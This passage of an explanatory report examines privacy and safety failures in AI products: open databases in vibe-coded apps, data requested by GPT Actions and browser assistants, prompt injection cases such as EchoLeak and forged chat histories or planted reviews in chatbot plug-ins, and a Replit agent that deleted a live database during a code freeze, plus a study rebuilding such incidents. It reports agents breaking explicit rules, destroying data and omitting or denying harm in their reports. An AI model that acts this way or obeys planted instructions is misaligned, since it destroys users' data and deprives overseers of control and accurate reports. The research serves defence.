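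Some of the findings are hard to dismiss as harmless, including more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, over 80,000 profiles from one forum, more than 200,000 chat messages, and 280,000 emails from a company to its customers. The researchers made further read-only requests but did not download whole databases, so the affected collections may be larger.

Crissy Field withheld the exact errors to avoid giving attackers instructions. KIberblick explains the familiar pattern behind such leaks, which closely resembles the one in Firebase. The browser contacts the database directly with a key that anyone can copy from the page. Access rules should then limit each visitor to their own entries, but these rules may be missing or too broad.

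*Handelsblatt* reported that data thieves could have exploited the gap for at least a year, but KIberblick describes no confirmed misuse.

Lovable told the newspaper that the problem affects the whole industry. Its documentation makes users responsible for ensuring that their apps are secure enough for their purpose. In 2025, Lovable disputed a public vulnerability record, Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), which described weak access rules that let strangers read or change data in apps built with Lovable. The company argued that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data.

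In September 2026 the security company UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in, and more than half contained personal data. UpGuard blamed apps built by AI coding agents, according to *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026). Another company, Red Access, found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable and three other services, and about 5,000 of them contained sensitive company data. Some of these services made apps public unless the user changed a setting, according to *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (Axios, 2026).

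The argument about responsibility is weaker. Some of Lovable's customers chose it because they can't write code, so they can hardly be expected to spot a faulty access rule. Lovable is in a much better position to check, and it does so to some extent. When a user publishes an app, a quick scan automatically looks for problems such as missing access rules. A more thorough scan runs only if the user starts it. A check for missing rules could easily pass an app whose rule admits every logged-in user, the kind of mistake 404 Media described at Chat & Ask AI.

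KIberblick recommends trying to read the data from an account that should have no access to it, a test that would catch both errors. The tester doesn't need an account if the entries are open to everyone, as in Crissy Field's analysis.

The model and the wrapper are hard to separate in these apps because two products are involved. The finished app may contain no AI at all, which would make its leak an ordinary software fault. But Lovable is an AI product, with a coding model and a wrapper that connects the database, runs the scans and publishes the result. A more careful model might have written a correct rule, and a stricter wrapper might have refused to publish the app without one. Such a leak may therefore pass both swap tests. If so, the model was part of the cause, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the Chat & Ask AI leak.

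None of these scans can show how large that share is, because none compares Lovable's apps with similar ones that people wrote by hand. Harry's 103 faulty apps suggest that the mistake is common in other software too. Researchers could have several coding models build the same app twice, once with a database that starts out open and once with one that starts out closed. Supabase has tightened the default settings for new projects, while existing tables keep their old permissions. If leaks are much rarer in the new projects even with the same coding models, the defaults caused most of the problem.

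## Custom GPTs, browser assistants and other integrations

With an integration, the model's output helps determine what the product sends to an outside service, whereas a tracker or an open database exposes a chat regardless of what the model does. The service's reply then becomes part of the model's input and can include text written by strangers.

### How a request leaves and a reply comes back

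Suppose Ana asks her medicine app whether a nearby pharmacy has ibuprofen. The scaffold gives the model her message and a plain-language description of the pharmacy's stock search, including the information the search needs. The model writes a request in the right format, and the scaffold sends it to the pharmacy. The scaffold then adds the pharmacy's reply to the model's input, and the model writes an answer for Ana.

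The request sent to the pharmacy could contain only the word "ibuprofen" or everything Ana has typed, including that she takes lithium. Its contents depend on both the information specified in the description and what the model includes from the chat.

| Step | Can data reach an outside service? | Can a stranger's text enter? |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold gives the model a description of the service | No | Yes, if an outsider wrote the description |
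| The model writes a request | Not yet | No |
| The scaffold sends the request | Yes | No |
| The reply joins the model's input | No | Yes |
| The client displays the answer | Yes, if the answer makes the client load something from another server | No |

The last row is easy to overlook. Genspark's embedded map was an example, because displaying the answer sent the user's words to Google.

### What GPT Actions ask for

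OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, without programming. Creators can connect their GPTs to outside services through integrations called Actions. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, collected 119,274 GPTs in May 2024 from OpenAI's store and a dozen other lists. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had Actions, but those GPTs used 4,592 different ones. Companies other than the GPT's creator ran 82.9% of these Actions.

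The study used a language model to sort the data requested by Actions into 145 types. About half of the Actions requested at least five types, and a fifth requested ten or more.

Among GPTs with Actions, 9.1% requested security credentials, which OpenAI prohibits. Most of these requests were for access keys and tokens. Only 0.7% of the GPTs asked for passwords, including a task manager called Cax TaskPal, which also asked for the user's username.

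Healthy Chef, a recipe GPT, shows how the model can contribute to exposing user data. It had one Action for finding recipes and another for advertising. When the researchers tested it, the recipe service received the ingredients and dietary preferences it needed, but the advertising service received the whole query, including health details. A more cautious model might have withheld those details from the advertiser. OpenAI could also have prevented the exposure by isolating the two Actions in the wrapper, but all Actions in a GPT share the same model input. The problem was limited in 2024 because about nine in ten GPTs with Actions had only one.

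Wu and colleagues read the Actions' descriptions but did not record live traffic. Descriptions are still better evidence than the privacy labels in app stores, because the model relies on an Action's description to write the request, while a privacy label doesn't affect how a phone app runs. But a description can't show what users typed or what the service did with it.

### When creators leave privacy to the model

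*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,286 GPTs, drawn from a collection of 343,122, whose Actions the team could read reliably. These Actions had 44,102 parameters, the fields the model fills in when it writes a request. The team classed about 35% of the parameters as personal or sensitive.

That figure covers very different kinds of data. A third of the sensitive parameters were for text from the conversation, and another third were for web addresses or the user's language. Passwords accounted for 779 and medical history for 98. The conversation parameters are probably the most worrying, because they can contain anything the user has typed.

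One creator's Action asked for the user's original request and told the model to replace names and other sensitive details with asterisks. Researchers built three small services and connected GPTs to them to see what such Actions receive. They report that the GPT passed on full conversations without redacting these details. A creator who doesn't want names can avoid receiving them this way by not requesting the text.

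Many creators may not know this. Some left OpenAI's sample Actions, including a demonstration pet shop, in their finished GPTs, which suggests to Wu and colleagues that they were not experienced developers. Ma, Maidhof and colleagues interviewed 23 GPT users, some of whom had also built GPTs, and found that the two roles were not clearly separate.

### Two measures of missing disclosure

OpenAI requires each Action to link to a privacy policy. Wu and colleagues compared these policies with the data the Actions requested and found that only 5.8% of the Actions disclosed their data collection consistently. The paper is unclear about whether this figure includes vague statements, such as a mention of "user data" that doesn't name any types.

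The true share is probably somewhat higher than 5.8%. In a manual check, about one in seven of the inconsistencies that the team's software had flagged were false alarms, and a single one is enough to exclude an Action from the 5.8%. The figure also understates how well many Actions did, since for almost half of them the policy covered, at least vaguely, more than half of the data they requested.

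Some of the policies were useless. Of those that appeared at least four times, a third belonged to other services, such as Google or GitHub, 27% were empty, and almost 4% were tracking pixels, which are invisible images that record a visit.

Carrillo and colleagues judged whole GPTs and asked only about personal data:

| Traceability | Meaning | GPTs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The policy explicitly mentions all the personal data requested | 792 (15%) |
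| Partial | The policy mentions some of it, or is vague | 2,258 (42.7%) |
| Broken | The policy is missing, inaccessible or mentions none of it | 2,004 (37.9%) |
| Not assessed | The policy is not in English | 232 (4.4%) |

The 15% figure makes disclosure look better than it is, because a GPT with no personal data to disclose, such as one that only looks up football results, can count as complete automatically. The team's breakdown by data type suggests that at most 42 of the 792 complete GPTs requested any personal data. Of the 398 GPTs listed as requesting an email address, 13 had complete disclosure.

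Poor disclosure doesn't prove that a GPT exposed users' data, because someone who asks a GPT to book a meeting expects the booking service to get their email address. The advertiser in Healthy Chef is a clearer case of exposure, since finding a recipe doesn't require an advertiser. Both teams collected their GPTs in spring 2024, and the store may have changed since.

### Assistants that read the page

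A browser assistant is an extension that answers questions about the page the user is visiting. It can therefore receive text that the user never typed into a chatbot, such as a medical record or an email from a friend.

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested ten popular assistants for the Chrome browser. They used each one on 10 public websites, such as news sites, and 10 private ones, such as a health portal and an email account. On each site they asked the assistant to summarize the page and then answer a question about it. They intercepted the traffic with a proxy, the same method researchers use on phone apps.

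Several assistants sent health records, students' grades or private messages to their makers' servers. Harpa did so even though its maker stated on the Chrome Web Store that it did not collect user data. Merlin was the only assistant that also copied what users typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the IRS website.

The researchers had asked for the summaries, and an assistant that runs its model on a server has to send the page's text there to produce them. Some users would expect that. Collecting the number in the tax form is harder to defend. Vekaria and colleagues call the collection of health records a clear violation of HIPAA, but that law mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It usually doesn't cover a browser extension that a patient chooses to install.

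Some browser assistants sent trackers data that was not needed for a summary. Merlin sent users' prompts to Google Analytics. Harpa and MaxAI sent the addresses of the pages users visited to Mixpanel, the analytics company that later lost data on OpenAI's customers.

Two of the assistants had better safeguards. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and the company's server then tried to fetch the page. This works for a news article, but the server can't open a health record that requires the patient's login, so users can't get summaries of private pages. Wiseone asked for permission on each new website, so its users have to answer more requests.

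Using a different model would not have protected any of this data, because the extension copied the page before any model received it. Running a model inside the browser could keep the page on the user's computer, but only if the extension's other code didn't send it elsewhere.

The team also tested whether the assistants remembered users. They used Google searches to present the user as a rich man from southern California, born in 1989, who liked horse sports, then asked the assistants yes-or-no questions about these details. Four assistants recognised all five attributes and used what they had learned to suggest holiday activities in a new tab.

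A control test without the searches weakens part of this result. Sider and Monica, two of the four, still answered yes to the questions about age and horse sports, perhaps because the questions were leading.

### When outside text acts as an instruction

In prompt injection, a model follows text from an outside source, such as an email, a web page or a product review, as if it were an instruction. Prompt injection can work because the model receives instructions and data in one stream and can't reliably tell them apart.

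Model developers try to prevent this by training the model to give the most weight to the application developer's instructions, less to the user's messages and the least to text from tools. This defence is part of the model, but it depends on the scaffold to label each part of the input with the correct source.

EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email, the email's text could make the model put confidential information into the answer. The client then sent the information to the attacker's server while displaying the answer, without the employee clicking anything.

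*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the case from public information, without reproducing the attack. Three of Microsoft's safeguards failed: a classifier that looked for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule limiting which servers the client could contact.

EchoLeak has been described as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use. But the known attack was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. EchoLeak therefore shows that a serious exposure was possible, but not that it harmed anyone.

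### Customer-service chatbots

Small businesses often add a chatbot to their website with a ready-made plug-in that passes visitors' questions to a commercial model. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plug-ins in *When AI Meets the Web* and found them on 10,417 websites in data from August 2024.

Eight of the plug-ins, used by about 8,000 sites, accepted the chat history from the visitor's browser without checking it. A visitor could therefore forge messages from the chatbot and, with seven of the eight, instructions from the developer. A model that gives the most weight to the developer would then give the same weight to the visitor's forged instructions. The likely victim of such an attack is the business that pays for the model.

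The other flaw was in fifteen plug-ins that could copy text from the business's website into the chatbot's knowledge base without separating the business's own words from customers' reviews. Someone could plant an instruction in a review, and the chatbot might follow it weeks later while answering another customer.

The team asked chatbots on 100 real online shops about complaints in existing reviews, without planting anything on the sites. Thirteen of the chatbots gave details from those reviews, so customers' text was already reaching the model. This shows that attackers could have reached the model through reviews, but not that anyone had done so. The true number may be higher, because the team asked each chatbot no more than five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss particular customers.

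### The case against the model and the case against the wrapper

EchoLeak would have failed if the model had treated the email only as material to search or summarise. A model that reliably ignored planted instructions would also protect every product built on it, including those made by small businesses unaware of prompt injection. That is a good reason to attribute the flaw to the model and to want its developers to fix it.

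But Microsoft could not have bought such a model in early 2025. Kaya and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a simulated shop, and ten of them followed an instruction planted in a review in at least one setup. The exception, Claude 3.5 Haiku, failed a different test, in which a visitor's own message made it misuse a notification tool every time. Newer models may do better. But if a model swap is limited to ordinary models of the time, it might well not have prevented EchoLeak.

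The wrapper could have stopped or at least weakened the attack in two places. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot had never used emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. The client could also have loaded images in answers only when the user asked, as email programs have long been able to do. It already blocked servers that Microsoft hadn't approved, but the attack went through an approved Microsoft service, which contacted the attacker's server on the client's behalf. Without automatic loading, the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link.

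Safeguards in the wrapper can fail too, as all three of Microsoft's did. Two of them, the classifier and the link filter, were meant to recognise dangerous text, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until it gets through. Training a model to resist planted instructions has the same weakness. Withholding a permission is much more dependable, because no wording can make a product send data over a connection it doesn't have. It also limits accidents that involve no attacker, such as coding agents deleting live data.

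Withholding data or permissions makes a product less useful. If Copilot can't read any outside email, an employee can't use it to find out what a customer asked for yesterday. Companies will therefore keep accepting some of the risk, and more resistant models would reduce the resulting damage.

The simulated shop offers the best evidence that both the wrapper and the model matter, because the team could change one and keep the other. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted review in nine of ten runs when the wrapper added it to the developer's instructions, but in only one of ten when the wrapper labelled it as text from a tool. With that safer label and the same instructions, models ranged from GPT-4o, which followed the review in none of ten runs, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed it in five. The same harm in these tests could therefore easily depend on both.

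### What the vendors changed

In May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes to the wrapper but none to the model. Copilot now removes certain links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to stop it from using outside messages in some situations.

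Kaya and colleagues told the makers of the eight plug-ins about the unchecked chat histories in October 2024. By December, the most widely used plug-in, which ran on about half of the affected sites, kept the history on its own server, and its maker had also tightened the default instructions to the model. The second most popular still accepted altered histories because some customers' setups relied on them, but it began logging a warning. The other six had not fixed the flaw by the time the paper appeared.

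The team also warned the makers of the two most popular plug-ins about planted reviews, and neither had acted. The researchers built an inexpensive tool that finds reviews and comments on a page so that a plug-in can leave them out. In a trial on ten shops, it identified the right parts with one false alarm and cost about five cents per page.

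## Coding agents that deleted live data

Coding agents write software, run commands and change databases, so one mistaken command can destroy data without any attacker. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for founders of software companies. He was using an agent from Replit, a platform where people make software by describing what they want. After about nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

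### The Replit deletion

Lemkin had called a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had told the agent not to make any more changes without explicit permission. The agent later wrote that it "ran database commands without permission", according to messages quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

The freeze existed only as text in the model's input. No part of Replit's software blocked commands during a freeze, and Lemkin concluded that users had no way to enforce one. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that on July 20, after the deletion, the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he complained about the problem.

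The agent could also reach live data while it was only supposed to be building, because Replit apps at the time used one database for both development and the published app. In its account, SaaStr calls this "the biggest issue" and admits that nobody there had imagined the two shared a database.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked, so SaaStr apparently lost time but no records. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain its wrong answer, though a more careful model might have expressed uncertainty.

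It is unclear why the agent ran the commands. It wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but this explanation may not be reliable, because a model will produce one on request and the agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need logs of the prompts, the tools' outputs and the model's reasoning. Press coverage of the Replit case relied on Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

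Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain of causes. A developer's design choices and the agent's surroundings, including any access it doesn't need, lead to an error in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does. The Replit deletion fits this account well, because either separate databases or a model that obeyed the freeze would have prevented it. The harm therefore passes the wrapper swap, and also the model swap if an ordinary mid-2025 model would have obeyed the freeze.

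### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reported that within days he announced separate databases for development and live data, better rollbacks and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. These are all changes to the software around the model. SaaStr welcomed them but doubted that the planning mode was a true code freeze.

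By December 2026, Replit's documentation stated that the agent cannot modify the live database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure take effect when the user publishes the app. Before that, Replit flags any changes that could remove data, and the user must approve them. This protects the database that Replit manages. If an app uses an outside database, such as one from Supabase, the agent may still be able to change it if it has the password.

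### Rebuilding an incident beside a control

News reports of such cases usually give a cause, but reporters can't test it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University developed a way to do so, called ROGUE-AI, which they describe in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuild a reported incident offline, along with a matched control that lacks only the hazard blamed for the incident, and run current models several times in both.

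The reconstruction of the Replit incident uses a small software project under a code freeze. A user reports that the search for executives is broken. The project's tests use the live database and recreate its table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair deletes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two probabilities:

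effect = Pr(harm | do(hazard)) − Pr(harm | do(no hazard))

The "do" means that the experimenters set the hazard themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in one of 549 control sessions (0.2%), so the estimated effect is nearly 18 percentage points.

A rebuild has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Check |
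|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some way of acting causes the harm when the hazard is present | A script that acts recklessly must cause the harm |
| Harm needs the hazard | No way of acting causes the harm in the control | The same script must cause no harm there |
| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Software compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard | A model from another company walks through the task |
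| Fidelity | Every detail comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | Software and a model from another company compare the rebuild with a list that ties each element to a sentence in the report |

Suppose the rebuilt incident is run with and without the hazard, and nothing else differs. If the agent can reach the hazard and the harm can't happen without it, the difference in harm rates measures the hazard's effect in the rebuild. Whether the result also applies to the real incident depends on whether the agent reaches the hazard by a natural path and how closely the rebuild matches the incident's details.

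Ordinary code checks the files, database rows or sent mail at the end of a session to determine whether harm occurred. The agents' own reports would have been unreliable, because Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

### Which incidents the team rebuilt

The team's software agents collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and checked them against more detailed sources. They confirmed 244 but corrected 76 of these. Two reports conflicted with the more detailed sources. One of the two said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

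Of the 244 confirmed incidents, 199 qualified for rebuilding. The team sorted them by root cause, the reason the agent's action did damage:

| Root cause | Incidents | Harm with the hazard, across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed text from an untrusted source (prompt injection) | 82 | 0–28% |
| Took a high-impact step without a confirmation or limit | 27 | 29–44% |
| Went beyond its task | 27 | 21–45% |
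| Acted on the wrong database, file, person or amount | 25 | 17–21% |
| Used a malicious or altered tool | 21 | 49–73% |
| Broke an explicit rule, such as a code freeze | 8 | 0–30% |
| Made up facts that someone relied on | 6 | 0–20% |
| Made an error worse while trying to fix it | 2 | 0–17% |
| Gave in to persuasion | 1 | 0% |

The team excluded incidents in which the vendor's own infrastructure failed or the agent did what a malicious owner wanted, because the agent made no harmful decision in them. This rule would exclude Chat & Ask AI's open database, for example. Every incident in the pool therefore has a model's decision among its causes, so the pool can't show how often AI products cause harm without such a decision.

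Real-world harm occurred in 72 of the 199 incidents, and 62 of those 72 had no attacker. The most common harm was lost data, in 32 cases. Security researchers used prompt injection in 76 of their 89 attacks on real products, but it accounted for only two of the 72 harmful incidents. Prompt injection may account for more of the harm than these figures suggest, because owners quickly notice a deleted database but may never learn that someone stole a copy.

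### How often current models repeated the mistake

Five current models ran each version of each rebuild three times. All of them still made the reported mistakes fairly often, but almost never without the hazard:

| Model | Harm with the hazard | Harm in the controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
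| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents, but that figure includes a second round of attempts. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 rebuilds, or 53%. The team then tried older or weaker models on the other 51 and reproduced the harm in 23 without changing the rebuilds. They reproduced another 16 by adjusting the rebuilds, for example by allowing more steps or restoring a missing product detail. The 53% is therefore a better guide to current models, and the 23 are evidence that newer models have stopped making some mistakes.

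The study reports that in the Replit rebuild, current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied widely by model. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 66 attempts, GPT-5.6-sol never did in three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did once in three. Gemini and DeepSeek must have wiped them nearly every time to bring the average up to half.

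In another case, an agent tidied a user's documents by copying them and deleting the originals. The files were empty placeholders for documents stored in Apple's iCloud, so the copies were empty too. The team recreated this case in two released products, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol. Both lost the files in all three attempts. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, avoided the mistake in the team's own test software, so better models can prevent some of this harm without a safer file system.

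### A warning at the right moment

The team also tested whether telling the agent about the hazard would help. For each model, they chose 7 to 11 rebuilds in which it had caused harm at least twice in three attempts, then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Harm across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A note of the same length that doesn't mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| The user repeats the rule | 67–80% |
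| A note that names the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note that names the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

In the Replit rebuild, the most effective note was a warning that the tests drop the live database. The notes appeared after each tool's output, so the agent read the warning just before choosing its next step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited most, with harm in only one of 40 sessions. The other models did worse, but each model had its own set of rebuilds, so the results don't rank them fairly.

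A scaffold could add such warnings, but someone must first know about the hazard. Lemkin could not have written one, because he didn't know that his databases were shared. Some models may also ignore a warning. The team replayed the harmful step in 208 sessions with various edits, and in 42 of them the model kept causing harm even when the hazard was stated just before. Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for 37 of the 42.

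Requiring a person's approval worked better. None of the five models caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm risky actions. But this user approved only what the task had asked for, while a busy person might approve everything. Requiring approval can also reduce the share of tasks a model finishes. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with it and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. The other four models finished a larger share with it than without.

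### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

Based on these results, removing the hazard would prevent about twice as much harm as switching from the worst model to the best. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the worst of the five, caused harm in about 33 of every 100 runs with the hazard. Removing the hazard would leave at most one harmful run, based on the highest control rate for any model, a reduction of 97%. Keeping the hazard but switching to GPT-5.6-luna, the best of the five, would leave 18, a reduction of 45%.

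The two shares add up to 142%. Nothing is wrong with the calculation, because some runs count twice. The two changes together prevent 32 plus 15 harmful runs, which makes 47, but there were only 33 to prevent. Either change alone would therefore have prevented at least 14 of them. If neither change causes new harm and the two together prevent all of it, the 33 runs divide as follows:

| Which single change would have prevented the harm? | Runs | Share |
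|---|---|---|
| Only removing the hazard | 18 | 55% |
| Either one | 14 | 42% |
| Only switching the model | 1 | 3% |

The hazard's share ranges from 55% to 97% and the model's from 3% to 45%, depending on how the 14 overlapping runs are divided between them. Splitting those runs evenly gives 76% and 24%, as does the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. This split is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that half of the overlap belongs to each cause.

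In the Replit rebuild, separating the databases would prevent a DeepSeek agent from deleting the data, and so would switching the agent to GPT-5.6-luna. Each change would get a share of about 100%, so the two shares overlap almost completely.

Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates that attribute 39.1% of oesophageal cancer deaths to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol and smaller shares to three other risks. The total is 115.8%, partly because the death of someone who smoked and drank can count under both. The paper solves this by reporting the combined effects separately, much like the middle row of the table above.

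The 97% is also partly a result of the study's design. A valid control must make the harm impossible however the agent behaves, so removing the hazard prevents nearly all the harm in any successful rebuild. A perfect model would also prevent all of it, but the calculation uses the best of five ordinary models. Using a better model increases the share of harm that switching models would prevent. On the 63 rebuilds that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could complete, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five. Switching from the worst of the five to the best would prevent 57% of the harm, while switching from the worst to Sonnet 5.5 would prevent 66%.

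The hazard is not always part of the wrapper. Replit's shared database was part of it because Replit designed the database, but the iCloud placeholders were on the user's own computer. The 97% therefore covers the agent's whole environment, and the wrapper's share may be much smaller.

Wang and colleagues also found that differences between rebuilds explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explain 2%. This seems to suggest that the environment matters more than the model, but the percentages depend on what the team compared, which was 108 very different situations and five fairly similar models. Adding a few of the older models would probably have raised the 2%.

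### How far to trust the rebuilds

The study starts from situations in which an agent has already failed, so the 18% to 33% figures don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use. The incidents come from public reports, which favour dramatic failures, and the team picked them to cover 38 combinations of setting and cause rather than in proportion to how often each occurs.

AI models also did most of the building. To check their work, the team had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had already rebuilt, without seeing the originals. The overall harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the originals. But the two sets agreed on whether the mistake recurred with the hazard and not without it for only six of the 11 incidents, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one incident. In seven of the 108 rebuilds, the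 controls differed from the incident in more than the hazard.

In the Replit rebuild, the records disappear when the agent runs the project's tests. This fits Lemkin's complaint, after the deletion, that Replit could not guarantee to run a test without deleting a database. But the agent's own account was that it ran commands after seeing empty query results, and no published log shows which version is right. The rebuild is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous, but weaker evidence of what happened at SaaStr.

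Missing details probably also explain many of the 12 rebuilds that never reproduced the harm. Seven of these involved destructive commands or cloud services, and their reports described the final command but little of the conversation that led to it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a limited period and share them with investigators on request. Researchers could then restart the agent just before the harmful command and would need to fill far fewer gaps with defaults.

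## What incident and vulnerability records say about the model's share of harm

Most estimates of what causes AI failures come from sorting published reports, because reproducing an incident alongside a control takes a lot of work. The strongest evidence against blaming the software around the model comes from one such study, *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which collected failures of chatbots and similar text products. It attributed 76% of the failures to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical flaws, and concluded that the limitations of language models are the main risk for companies that deploy them.

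Unlike the auditors who looked for trackers and open databases, Le Jeune and colleagues did not start from a suspected component.

### How RealHarm arrived at 76%

The team reviewed more than 700 incidents from sources including the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm involving AI. They kept a case only if the product took in text and answered in text, the conversation (or much of it) was public, and the failure could hurt the deployer, the company that runs the chatbot. Of the 68 conversations that remained, 52 were cases of model flaws, 10 of abuse and 6 of technical flaws.

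The requirement for a published conversation excludes most data leaks. When a company leaves its database open, as Codeway did with Chat & Ask AI, the chatbot usually hasn't misbehaved in any conversation. People whose chats reach an advertising firm probably never find out, so they have nothing to post.

The collection is narrower still because it includes only harm to the deployer, so a user's loss counts only if it also hurts the company. In 87% of the cases the main damage was to the company's reputation, and absurd or offensive answers are the kind of failure that people share.

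A screenshot also doesn't show what the model received. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company whose document search broke when a routine job changed how the documents were indexed. The search kept returning results, most of them presumably irrelevant, and the model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained. Anyone who saw only those answers would probably have blamed the model. Le Jeune and colleagues' analysis of causes gives no rule for telling such a case from a model flaw, so some of the 52 may be wrapper faults.

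Their own test of safeguards shows that the categories overlap. They ran the conversations through ten moderation systems, which are filters that a company can add to its product. The commercial services flagged between 10% and 50% of the harmful conversations. An ordinary filter could therefore have stopped some of these failures, which would pass the wrapper swap as well as the model swap. But even the best of these services missed about half, partly because a filter can't detect a false statement without a source to check it against. The argument for attributing false answers to the model therefore holds up fairly well.

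The authors work for Giskard, a company that tests AI products, so they have a commercial interest in the finding that models' answers are the main danger. However, they acknowledge the study's limits and warn readers not to treat the collection as a quantitative benchmark. The 76% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points even if the 68 cases were a random sample, which they are not.

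### Security flaws in AI software

Security records suggest the opposite. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied 295 advisories that mention language models or related tools. An advisory warns users of a software package about a flaw in it. GitHub, a site where developers share code, published these advisories between January 2025 and January 2026.

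The team found no new type of coding weakness, and the most common types are much older than chatbots. Code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code, was the most common, with 24 advisories. Command injection, which is closely related, had 22, as did unsafe deserialization, in which a program loads stored data without checking it and may run code hidden inside.

This result partly reflects how advisories work. Advisories use a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, so a fault specific to language models would probably be filed under an existing heading. Developers also don't normally issue an advisory because a model invented a fact. When the team labelled 100 of the advisories by hand, using a list of risks specific to language models, none fell under misinformation. In RealHarm, misinformation was the most common hazard, accounting for more than a third of cases.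 The two studies' results differ mainly because they collected different kinds of failure.

The hand labels also show that many of the flaws are not purely conventional. The team put 44 advisories under supply chain (faults in the packages and tools a product depends on), 20 under excessive agency (too much freedom for the model to act) and 18 under prompt injection. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label. In one recurring pattern, an attacker's text influences the model, which passes the text to a tool that runs it as a command.

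Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components for *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. Five researchers traced how each attack would work to see whether it needed the model. Only 41 required a language model to do something, such as write code or choose a tool. Another 75 affected software for language models but could be exploited without involving the model. The team classed the remaining 2,772 as unrelated to language models.

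The model's share is therefore 1.4% of all the vulnerabilities, or 35% of the 116 that concern language models. The 35% figure is more useful here because the 230 components include general machine-learning tools that may never run a chatbot.

Even in the 41, the model's involvement doesn't make it the faulty part. In Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, an attacker could get the model to write a malicious expression. Langroid then evaluated it, which could let the attacker run commands on the computer. Another ordinary model might well have written the same expression, and the developers could fix the flaw by restricting what the program evaluates, whichever model they use. Ma and colleagues identified a software fix for all 116 vulnerabilities, so all 41 pass the wrapper swap. This result was likely, however, because vulnerability databases are designed for flaws that a software update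 can fix.

### How the coding rules change the answer

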